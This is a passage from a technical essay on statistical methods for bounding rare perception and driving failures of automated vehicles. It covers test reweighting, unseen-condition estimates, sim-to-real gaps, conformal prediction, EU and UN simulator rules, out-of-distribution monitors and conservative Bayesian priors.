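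Suppose the system passes n tests in each condition without a failure. The chance of this is at most e^(−Σ n × f). Values of f that would make a clean test less than 5% likely can be ruled out at 95% confidence, which leaves those with

Σ n × f ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

The total in deployment, Σ d × f, is then highest if all the remaining failure probability is in the condition with the most deployment exposure per test. The upper confidence bound is therefore

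3.0 × the largest value of d/n.

If the test has the same mix as deployment, d/n is 1/N in every condition, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise the bound rises by a factor of R, the largest ratio of deployment share to test share.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, the rarest of which accounts for only six tests, or 0.2%. If the shares match, the bound is 0.001. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises 51-fold to 0.051, as if the engineers had run only 59 tests with the correct mix. (The exact bound is 0.040, as the formula errs on the safe side.)

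Extra tests can protect against this in advance:

| Tests | Bound if the shares match | Worst bound if any one share may rise by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 300 more in the rarest class | 0.001 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in each of the five classes | 0.001 | 0.001 |

For the case where the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands, an earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger gives 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (The paper prints 0.002, apparently leaving out the factor of 3.0.) Ehrenberger's formula averages the values of d/n, weighting each by its share in deployment, but a safe bound has to use the largest value.

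For a car with a limit of one failure in 20 million encounters, the padding adds little simulation. With the weather shares from the first example, a car that completed 60 million simulated encounters without a failure would have faced low sun with spray in about 60,000 of them. If that share rose from 0.1% to 1% in deployment, the bound would weaken from one in 20 million to one in 2 million. Another 540,000 encounters in low sun with spray and 60,000 in rain, all without a failure, would restore the original bound with only 1% more simulation. The engineers must decide in advance how much each share might change, and the simulated detector must fail as often as the real one.

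### Operational profiles with thousands of cells

Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in service its operational profile. Pai considers describing this profile carefully a key part of defining the operational design domain. A few weather classes make a very coarse profile, because two images taken in rain can differ greatly.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs much more finely, into small cells instead of weather conditions. They calculate the probability of a misclassification with the same weighted sum, taken over these cells. To estimate each cell's share, they fit a smooth density to collected data. Within each cell, they draw random inputs and count how many the network misclassifies. They then combine the estimates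 and their variances into an upper confidence bound.

Their simplest example has two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells. If all cells were equally common, the network would misclassify 0.30% of inputs. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises the estimate to 0.49%, because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two classes, where most errors occur. On images of handwritten digits, the weighting made the estimate much lower. An average that weights all test cases equally can therefore be too low or too high.

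The paper reports a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% for the two-dimensional example, barely above the estimate. But the calculation seems to use the reported variance as a standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that the collected data represent actual operation. Dong and colleagues warn that this is often untrue, because developers tend to collect balanced training data so that the network learns every category equally well. They suggest reweighting the data, generating more with a generative model, or estimating the profile again during operation.

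Cells without data are harder to handle because there are no labels to show the right answer. The method instead treats the majority vote of the network's own predictions in the cell as correct. If the network is wrong about most of a cell, its errors there count as correct. Camera images produce far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few variables and sample small regions around images they already have. This makes the method practical, for example for an underwater robot in a simulator, but the result provides no direct evidence about scenes unlike any in the collection.

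### Conditions missing from the test

If a condition never occurred in the test, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and both the largest ratio and the chi-squared divergence are infinite. Reweighting can't help because the test has no results for that condition.

It is still possible to estimate how common such conditions are. The Good–Turing method, which Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, adapt to machine learning, uses the conditions that occurred exactly once:

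share of encounters in unseen conditions ≈ (number of conditions seen once) / (number of encounters).

The share of encounters whose condition occurs only once in the data estimates the chance that the next encounter will bring a new condition. If we remove one encounter at random, its condition is missing from the remaining data exactly when it occurred only once, so this share is the chance that the removed encounter would be new to the rest.

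Suppose engineers record 100,000 encounters and find 40 conditions that each occurred once. The estimated share of encounters involving unseen conditions is then 40/100,000, or 0.04%. If the car failed in every such encounter, this would add 4 failures per 10,000 encounters. Even if it failed in only one in 1,000 of them, this would add 4 failures per 10 million encounters, eight times a limit of one in 20 million.

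The result is an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. To get a bound, engineers can fix their list of conditions, record a new set of encounters and check whether any falls outside the list. By the rule of three, 60 million new encounters without an unlisted condition would show with 95% confidence that unlisted conditions occur in fewer than one encounter in 20 million. Simulation can't supply these encounters, because a simulator draws only from conditions that somebody has programmed. Ordinary cars with human drivers can record them instead. At two encounters an hour, 100,000 customers' cars driven for 300 hours a year would record 60 million in a year, without exposing anyone to the automated system. Their sensors would have to record enough detail to show that a condition was new.

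The method assumes that encounters are independent draws from the distribution that the car will meet in deployment. Engineers can't use recordings from Germany to estimate how often a car in Norway will meet a reindeer. Encounters on the same trip also aren't independent. If one hailstorm produces 30 encounters, hail won't count as a condition seen once, even though the engineers recorded only one hailstorm, and their estimate of how often new conditions appear will be too low. Counting the days on which each condition appeared, instead of encounters, avoids much of this problem. If ten conditions each appeared on only one of 500 recorded days, engineers should expect a new condition about once every 50 days.

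Popov and colleagues' recordings contain more than 20,000 changes between eight driving states. Of the 56 possible kinds of change, seven never occurred and two occurred only once. From the two that occurred once, the estimated share of changes that are of an unseen kind is at most about 1 in 10,000. This estimate is only rough, because some of the seven are physically impossible and successive changes by one car are related. Still, the recordings leave gaps even when driving is described with only eight states.

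The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers define a condition. If they record only whether it is day or night, they will soon have seen every condition, whereas if they record the temperature to a thousandth of a degree, almost every encounter will be new. Pal and colleagues split 14 activities in data from wearable motion sensors into 78 conditions by also distinguishing the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the data belonged to conditions with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. These percentages come from observed frequencies, which give unseen conditions a probability of zero, so they show how thin the data are but not how much is missing.

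For a safety calculation, two situations would ideally count as different conditions whenever the detector fails at different rates in them, but nobody has a complete list of such differences. Merging conditions makes the unseen share look smaller, so a low share calculated from a coarse list is weak evidence that the test was complete.

More data may also reduce the unseen share only slowly. If ten times as many encounters contained 130 conditions seen once instead of 40, the share would fall by only about two-thirds, from 0.04% to 0.013%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when dangerous triggering events have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any developer can afford. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs could reduce exposure to unseen conditions, but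 only to those it detects as unfamiliar.

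## What if the real detector fails where the simulated one does not?

Reweighting corrects for a different mix of conditions, but only if the detector fails equally often in each condition during the test and on the road. A simulated detector may not. Suppose that the invented car from the weather example was tested in a simulator, and that in clear weather the real car fails in 10 encounters per million instead of 1. With the test mix unchanged, the total rises from 2.44 failures per million to

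0.95 × 10 + 0.49 + 1.00 = 10.99.

Knowing the exact mix of conditions would not help, because the simulator gave the wrong failure probability for the most common one.

### Why the same scene produces different errors

A renderer may get the shine of wet asphalt or the texture of a dark coat slightly wrong, and a detector can respond to details that a person would never notice. These differences in appearance are the most obvious source of error, but there are others.

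Some errors arise inside the sensor. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, and a very strong reflection can bounce between the lens and the light-sensitive chip, creating points where there is no object. *VisionSIM* (2026) includes this glare in a simulated copy of a commercial lidar. It also models the sensor's response to a light pulse and the distortion caused by too many photons arriving at once. Modelling all three effects reduced the copy's distance error by about 1.53 metres, which is more than the 1-metre safety margin in the earlier braking example.

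A simulator can also lack something that matters. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines digital twins of two roadside lidar sites, neither of which included any walking pedestrians. The simulated frames had about 220,000 laser points each, while the real test frames were cropped to 50,000, and simulated objects were smaller and sparser than real ones. Correcting such differences improved the results of detectors trained on the twins more than any change to the detectors did.

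Finally, other road users react to the vehicle. In open-loop testing, the traffic does not respond to the vehicle, as when it is replayed from a recording. If the simulated car brakes harder than the recorded one did, the driver behind still moves as recorded. In closed-loop testing, simulated drivers respond, but the result depends on how well they are modelled. Once the real and simulated cars act differently, the two encounters diverge, and later errors occur in different scenes.

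A real car may also move differently from the simulated one. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) transferred a driving program from a simulator to a full-size Ford van. They distinguish an observation gap (a real camera gives a noisy and partly blocked view) from a dynamics gap (the same command moves a real van differently). The two gaps make each other worse, because unfamiliar observations lead to unreliable commands, which the van then carries out in an unfamiliar way. After they added software to translate both observations and commands, the van could follow a car, avoid obstacles and handle stop signs. This was a proof of concept and provides no evidence about rare failures.

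### One detector, two versions of a scene

Running the same detector on real images and on simulated copies of them shows how much the simulated images change its performance. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) does this with reconstructed driving scenes. On the reconstructions, several detectors trained on real data reached only 47.5% to 57.6% of their mean average precision on the corresponding real frames. When a generative model made the reconstructions look more realistic, the figure rose to nearly 70% for one detector. A broader score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, exceeded 76% of its value on real frames for all the detectors.

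These detectors did worse in simulation, which might seem to make the simulation a cautious test. But an average can't show whether the misses involve the same objects. Take an invented comparison of 10,000 vehicles:

| | Found in the real image | Missed in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the simulated image | 9,000 | 100 |
| Missed in the simulated image | 600 | 300 |

The detector misses 9% of vehicles in simulation and only 4% in reality, but a quarter of its real misses, 100 out of 400, do not occur in the simulation. If those 100 are all black cars at dusk, simulated tests will not reveal them. Studies of matched scenes would be more useful for safety if they published all four numbers.

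A simulator can still be good for choosing between detectors. *DriveE2E* found that models kept their relative performance as long as training and testing used the same type of sensor data. A safety assessment, however, needs the absolute failure probability of the whole vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that methods for making simulated data more realistic usually process one type of sensor data offline. The paper instead compares how perception gaps affect driving behaviour during live runs in simulation, mixed reality and the real world.

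### The matched-encounter bound

The same comparison works for whole encounters. Engineers record a real encounter, then re-create it in the simulator with the same positions, speeds and weather. If the real car fails, the simulated car either fails too or does not, so

P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(only the real car fails).

Both cars can't fail together more often than the simulated car fails. Therefore

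P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(only the real car fails).

Simulation can measure the first term on the right to any precision, but measuring the second requires real encounters. If 10,000 matched encounters include no case in which only the real car fails, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for the second term. Even a trillion simulated encounters without a failure would not lower that bound, which is 6,000 times the limit of one in 20 million used in earlier examples.

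In this case, the simulation may have contributed nothing. If none of the 10,000 real encounters ended in failure, the rule of three gives the same bound of 3 in 10,000 without any simulator. Matching helps only when there are failures to compare. Suppose the real car failed 20 times and the simulated car failed in all of those encounters. The real results alone give an upper bound of 29 in 10,000. If a long simulation puts the simulated car's failure probability at 20 in 10,000, the matched bound is 20 + 3 = 23 in 10,000, which is a small improvement.

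Engineers would need at least 60 million matched encounters to support a limit of one in 20 million this way, as many as they would need to test the car directly.

The count is also easy to bias. An error model draws its errors at random, so engineers who reran the simulation until it reproduced each real failure would never record a case in which only the real car failed. They have to fix the number of simulated runs per encounter in advance, and they can't correct the simulator after a mismatch and then count the same encounter as a success. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, corrections to the digital twins typically kept only a quarter to three quarters of their validation benefit on test data. The last round of corrections at one site kept about 85%, but its validation frames came from the same recording sessions as the test frames, so fresh encounters on other days would be a harder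 test.

### Choosing hard real tests

One way to lower the second term is to test where the real car is most likely to fail on its own. Suppose engineers believe that such failures occur mainly in low sun with spray, which makes up one encounter in 1,000. They stage 10,000 of these encounters, and in none of them does only the real car fail. The probability of such a failure in these conditions is then at most 3 in 10,000, and its contribution to the total is at most

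0.001 × 0.0003 = 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 3.3 million encounters. Sixty thousand staged encounters would bring the contribution down to one in 20 million.

This does not cover the other 99.9% of encounters. To cover those, the engineers need an assumption, such as that failures that occur in the real car but not in the simulation are at least 1,000 times rarer in ordinary encounters than in the staged ones. With 10,000 staged encounters, the total bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 1.7 million. If the assumed factor is only 10, the bound is one in 33,000.

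To choose the hard tests, the engineers can use known weaknesses of the real sensors, such as black paint for a lidar or glare for a camera, and recorded scenes in which the real and simulated detections already disagree. These are better guides than the encounters in which the simulated car came closest to failing. Testing those encounters will show whether the simulator exaggerates known dangers, but the engineers are looking for failures that happen where the simulated car has no difficulty.

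### Assuming that the difference changes smoothly

Tests that record only success or failure discard information. If engineers measure how far from an obstacle the car stops, each test also gives some evidence about similar, untested situations.

Imagine tests with a stopped vehicle at sideways offsets 20 centimetres apart. At every tested offset, the real car stops at most 0.5 metres closer to the obstacle than the simulated car. Assume that this difference changes by no more than 2 metres for each metre of offset. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how quickly a quantity can change. Every offset in the range is within 10 centimetres of a tested one, so the difference is at most

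0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 metres.

If the simulated car always stops with more than 0.7 metres to spare, the real car never hits the obstacle at any offset in the range. This doesn't depend on counting failures, so the rule of three doesn't limit it. But it covers only one variable, and testing every combination of six variables with ten settings each would take a million tests.

The assumed limit on how fast the stopping distance changes is also doubtful for a detector. In the Philadelphia crash, automatic braking required a confidence of 5 out of 5. The limit would not hold at such a threshold, because a slight change in the light can move a detection from just above it to just below it, and the car would then fail to brake at all rather than stop half a metre later. The test results are also partly random, so one run at each offset does not show the worst result at that offset.

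Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, develop this kind of reasoning into a general method. Despite the title, they bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, not between a simulator and a real system. They treat the simulator as a close approximation of reality and leave measurements with real data to future work. The difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state is at most

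fitted gap + L × ε + δ.

The fitted gap is a function of the robot's state and the command it receives. Here ε is the distance to the nearest sampled state, L limits how quickly the difference can change between samples, and δ accounts for the error from averaging a limited number of random runs. The method assumes that L exists and that the simulator's randomness has a bounded variance. In the experiments, L and the variance bound are estimated from simulator data.

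One test of the method used a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator were not random, caused 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller, which allowed for the larger gap, caused none. By the rule of three, that supports a collision probability below 3 in 1,000. A second controller kept a simulated pendulum within its limits on average over 1,000 runs.

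For the robot, Sangeerth and colleagues report a 95.95% guarantee that the average path meets the specification. It does not cover each individual path, and a safety assessment of rare failures is concerned with the unusual ones. The number itself is questionable as well. With the variance limit of 0.007, the margin of 0.01 and the 1,000 repetitions given in the paper, its formula puts one of the error probabilities at

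0.007 / (0.01² × 1,000) = 7%,

where the paper has 0.28%. Recalculating all of them lowers the guarantee to about 57%. The proof also limits the error for one state and command at a time, while the guarantee needs the limits to hold for all of them together.

### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

A third approach uses real trials to correct the simulator's average. Count each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The estimate is then

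real failure probability ≈ average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs.

Suppose that in 1,000 matched encounters, both cars fail in 70, only the real car fails in 30 and only the simulated car fails in 10. The simulated car therefore fails in 8% of them. If a much larger simulation gives the same rate, the correction adds (30 − 10)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, for an estimate of 10%. The estimate's standard error is about 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the 1,000 real results alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take almost 2,300 real encounters.

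*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains that, for this method, a simulator's error has to be as constant as possible from one trial to the next but does not have to be small. A simulator that always places a robot's gripper 2 centimetres too far to the left is easy to correct. When crashes are rare, though, nearly all the results are zeros. If the real and simulated cars both succeed in all 10,000 matched encounters, the measured correction and its standard error are both zero, but the upper bound on the share of encounters where only the real car fails is still 3 in 10,000. The method saves real trials when failures are common, so it is more useful for measuring a detector's miss rate than a crash rate.

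The same paper describes an alternative that needs no matched pairs. Engineers assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality and add it to the simulated result. Overestimating the gap weakens the result, while underestimating it makes the result wrong. For a limit of one in 20 million, they would have to justify a gap smaller than that, which is as hard as justifying the failure probability itself.

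All three approaches therefore replace real encounters with assumptions. Hard tests require an assumption about how rarely the real car fails in ordinary encounters where the simulated one does not. Smoothness requires one about how the detector behaves between tests. Paired trials need the weakest assumption, that the pairs are a fair sample of deployment, but they also help least with rare failures.

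### A guarantee that failed silently

Instead of predicting the failure rate, some engineers have the perception system report how uncertain it is. Conformal prediction is a popular method for this because it can turn the output of any trained model into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Conformal prediction needs calibration data, which are labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Engineers score how wrong the model was on each example. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, they use the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the image comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that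 it is among the lowest 900 and the set contains the correct answer. The proof holds for any model, but it fails if the new images come from a different distribution.

In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured what happens when the real detector fails where the simulated one does not. A spacecraft that inspects or repairs a satellite has to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). Labelled photographs from orbit are scarce, so developers train and calibrate on rendered images. Chenni and colleagues used a public collection of 59,960 rendered images of a satellite and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a physical model of it. Of the photographs, 6,740 were taken in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from Earth, and 2,791 under a direct lamp that caused strong reflections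 and lens flare.

The network locates 11 known points on the satellite. Calibration gives each point a disk that should contain its true position, with a larger disk where the network is less confident. The set of possible poses contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their disks. If no pose does, the set is empty, which warns the operator. The dangerous outcome is a nonempty set that excludes the true pose, because nothing in the output indicates a problem.

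| Target and light | Coverage, rendered calibration | Silent failures | Coverage, translated calibration | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, diffuse | 80.4% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |
| 90%, direct | 66.0% | 18.1% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| 80%, diffuse | 31.2% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| 80%, direct | 10.6% | 40.9% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
| 70%, diffuse | 10.4% | 43.5% | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| 70%, direct | 1.5% | 26.0% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

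Coverage is the share of photographs for which the set contained the true pose. With a target of 95%, calibration on rendered images gave coverage of 96.6% in diffuse light and 96.8% in direct light. An engineer who checked only that target would have concluded that the guarantee still held on real images.

The remedy changes only the calibration images. An image translation model makes each rendered image look like the photographs without changing the satellite's shape or position, so the original label remains correct. Chenni and colleagues tried two such models, CycleGAN (used for the table) and DUNIT, and got nearly identical coverage. The translated images only have to make the network err as it does on real images, even if a person could tell them from photographs. This is essentially the condition a perception error model must meet.

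This makes the answer less precise. In two example photographs with a 90% target, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. At a 95% target, coverage with CycleGAN fell slightly short, at 94.5% and 93.7%. A small share of photographs seem to produce errors so severe that none of the thresholds covers them.

Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy restores no formal guarantee. Coverage could still fall below the target by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of scores on translated and real images, and measuring that distance requires labelled real images. The test also favoured the method, because the translation models learned from unlabelled photographs in the same collection as the test photographs. The method could fail again under lighting that is missing from that collection.

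Even with perfect calibration data, conformal prediction would not get a car to one failure in 20 million, because a finite threshold at that level requires about 20 million labelled calibration examples. The method is better suited to giving the planner a sensible margin around each detection, so the car can slow down when the detector is unsure.

### What regulators require of a simulator

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of Annex III covers the credibility of simulators. It requires a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to document how it manages its simulation software, the competence of the people who use it, where the data came from, the assumptions and known limits of the models, and how it has checked the results against reality.

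The checks can cover the sensor models, the vehicle model or the complete system. The regulation suggests comparing quantities such as the detection rate, speeds over time and the moment braking begins. The manufacturer must find out which inputs affect the results most. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how that uncertainty affects the results. If the remaining uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

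These requirements address most of the sources of error described above, but they leave the manufacturer to set and justify the crucial number, the threshold for agreement between simulation and reality. The regulation also calls for validation scenarios sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. A well-chosen set of tests can make that plausible for ordinary driving, but the matched-encounter bound shows that, without further assumptions, no practical number of tests can establish it for failures that occur once in millions of encounters.

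The rules on simulators, in Part 4 of the regulation, did not change in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts in March, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. JRC, the Commission's research centre, has published guidance on the regulation, with an appendix on assessing virtual tests.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to interpret the rules and covers frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations. An amendment proposed in June, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the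 scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The UN adopted two instruments with different legal status. The first is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, these countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The second is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to put into effect through its own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, partly to decide how it might relate to domestic rules. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, available from EUR-Lex, already has an annex on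 the credibility of virtual tests.

Part 4 of the EU regulation sets no maximum for failures that occur only in the real car. If a manufacturer compared its simulator with 200 matched track tests and found no such failure, it could rule out only failure probabilities above 1.5% per encounter, even if the simulator agreed with the track in every other respect.

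## What can monitoring, prior evidence and staged release add?

When simulation and matched tests leave too much doubt about rare failures, engineers can strengthen the case for release by adding a monitor that makes the car brake when a camera image looks unfamiliar, counting the evidence they had before testing began, or releasing a few vehicles first and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong.

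### A monitor in the fault tree

An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that checks whether an image resembles the main detector's training data. One type compresses the image into a few numbers and measures how far they are from their usual values. Another rebuilds the image from those numbers and raises an alarm if the copy is poor.

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, place such a monitor in a fault tree. The detector and the monitor share one small graphics processor, and both must answer within 250 milliseconds. Without the monitor, the car fails to brake for an obstacle if the detector misses it or answers too late. With the monitor, the tree gains an AND gate:

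no braking = (detector misses or is late) AND (monitor is silent or late).

The monitor can raise no alarm for two reasons. It may classify an unfamiliar image as familiar, which is a missed alarm. Or it may correctly classify the image as familiar while the detector still misses the obstacle, and no improvement to the monitor will prevent that.

Suppose a detector misses obstacles in 1% of familiar images and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of images are unfamiliar. The table shows what a monitor adds if it never raises a false alarm.

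| Monitor | Calculation | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.3 | 1.58% |
| Recognises 90% of unfamiliar images | 0.0098 + 0.006 × 0.1 | 1.04% |
| The same, but late for 5% of images | 0.0098 + 0.006 × 0.145 | 1.07% |
| Perfect | 0.0098 | 0.98% |

A monitor that recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar images therefore removes only about a third of the misses.

Yuhas and Easwaran tested their design on simulated city driving with artificial rain. They trained both networks on images with little or no rain and treated eight of the ten rain levels as unfamiliar, a much larger share of unfamiliar conditions than most cars would meet. Their risk score counts a failure to brake three times as heavily as braking for nothing. Adding the monitor lowered the score from 0.634 to 0.210, a reduction of two-thirds. The paper's figure of 42.3% is the difference between the two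 scores. They reduced the detector's images from 192 to 160 pixels across to make room on the processor for the monitor. They found no workable combination at five images a second instead of four.

Most of the remaining risk came from unnecessary braking. But a system with a score of 0.210 could still miss obstacles in up to 7% of images, so the experiment shows one way to design monitors but provides no evidence about rare failures.

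The calculation also assumes that the two networks' answers are independent when both arrive on time. Under that assumption, more frequent alarms increase a monitor's calculated benefit, even if the alarms are random. A real monitor could do better than calculated if it recognises the rain that causes the detector to fail, or worse if the detector misses a dark car on an ordinary-looking evening. Yuhas and Easwaran also treat successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because the weather hardly changes from one image to the next.

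Engineers can avoid the first assumption by measuring how often the monitor fails to flag the detector's misses. If it flags all of 300 independent misses, the rule of three supports a claim that it fails on fewer than 1% of misses. This result may not hold after the detector is updated because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a safety subsystem's success rate depends on which failures the learned software passes to it. If retraining removes the misses that were easiest to recognise, the same monitor will catch a smaller share of the rest.

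### Assuming the worst prior

Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. The assessor expresses that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability, and updates it with the test results. This lets the assessor count careful design and earlier checks as evidence. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior.

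Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only a partial belief about the failure probability, not a full prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives examples of such beliefs: confidence that the failure probability is below some value, confidence that it is zero, or an expected chance of passing a given number of tests. The method considers every prior that fits the stated belief and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

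Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails in at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. Clean tests count in favour of low failure probabilities, so the worst prior makes the good systems as bad as the belief allows and puts the full 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n tests without a failure,

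confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

With n = 830, this is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The number of tests depends strongly on the initial belief:

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 tests for a different kind of 95% confidence. By comparison, an assessor needs fewer tests with a strong prior and more with a weak one. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, because the prior already implies the conclusion. No number of failure-free tests can support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000, because the worst-case prior allows every good system to fail at exactly that rate.

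For a limit of one failure in 20 million encounters, 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower would reduce the requirement from 60 million failure-free encounters to about 17 million. That reduction is useful, but 17 million real encounters are still too many to test before release.

### When a car fails or moves

Zhao and colleagues used this conservative method, with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, to reduce the requirement of 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. The strong prior does not reduce the mileage in their example with 43 deaths. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers in that case, the method needs 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis.

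Moving to another city also requires more miles. Suppose the cars have completed their 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for them, they need another 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, they need 170 million, which is more than the first city required. This is because the assessor has a strong belief about the cars' safety in the first city but only a comparison for the second. A very long clean record in the first city can even weaken the case for the second, because the most plausible explanation for such a record becomes that the first city is less dangerous.

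*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a car that has driven through the winter and will continue into the summer. In the paper's invented example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and this difference is used to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. For each season, the example also assumes 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

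### Too many clean tests

All of these calculations assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor express doubt about that assumption. Its model has two parameters, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure follows another failure. The assessor states how strongly they believe that failures cluster, and the method again uses the worst prior.

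In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the method gives 99% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 21,000 demands. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor has 70% confidence that a system fails in at most 1 in 100,000 demands. The assessor also allows a 0.35% chance that it fails more than once in 10,000, but in such long runs that a test campaign would almost certainly see none of its failures. A system of the first kind passes 100,000 tests with probability 0.37, while the second passes almost always. Confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 is then

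0.7 × 0.37 / (0.7 × 0.37 + 0.0035) = 98.7%.

The first system has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests without a failure, and after such a run the same formula gives a confidence of only 0.9%. Even a reliable system that sometimes fails would be very unlikely to produce such a clean record. Salako and Zhao suggest other explanations that the assessor would have to rule out, such as tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

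This reversal does not occur if the system might have no faults, since a perfect system could pass any number of tests. That exception could apply to a simple shutdown system but hardly to a learned detector. A few failures can also help, because a mixture of failures and successes shows that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

### Can simulation justify the prior?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come partly from simulation. This is not circular in itself, provided the engineers don't count the same runs again as test evidence. But simulated runs show how the simulated car behaves, so a belief about the real car also requires a belief about the simulator:

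prior confidence ≥ P(simulator is accurate enough) × P(car meets the goal, if the simulator is accurate enough).

If engineers are 80% sure of the simulator, even an unlimited number of clean runs guarantees only 80% prior confidence. They would then need about 35 million clean encounters on the road to meet the limit of one in 20 million, compared with 17 million with 90% prior confidence.

Engineers reason in a circle if they trust the simulator because the simulated car performs well. They need separate evidence that the simulator is accurate, but even 10,000 clean matched encounters support a bound 60,000 times weaker than this example's goal of one failure in 200 million. Anyone who claims 80% or 90% confidence that the car meets that goal is relying mostly on judgement.

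A track record would be better evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, proved as safe as intended over long service. They see the best prospects in simple safety subsystems with no learned components, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They leave the question of how to justify strong enough beliefs about a whole automated car to further research.

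Simulation can justify starting a small supervised trial without this difficulty, because the assessor then needs confidence in only a much weaker claim.

### Records that merge misses and false alarms

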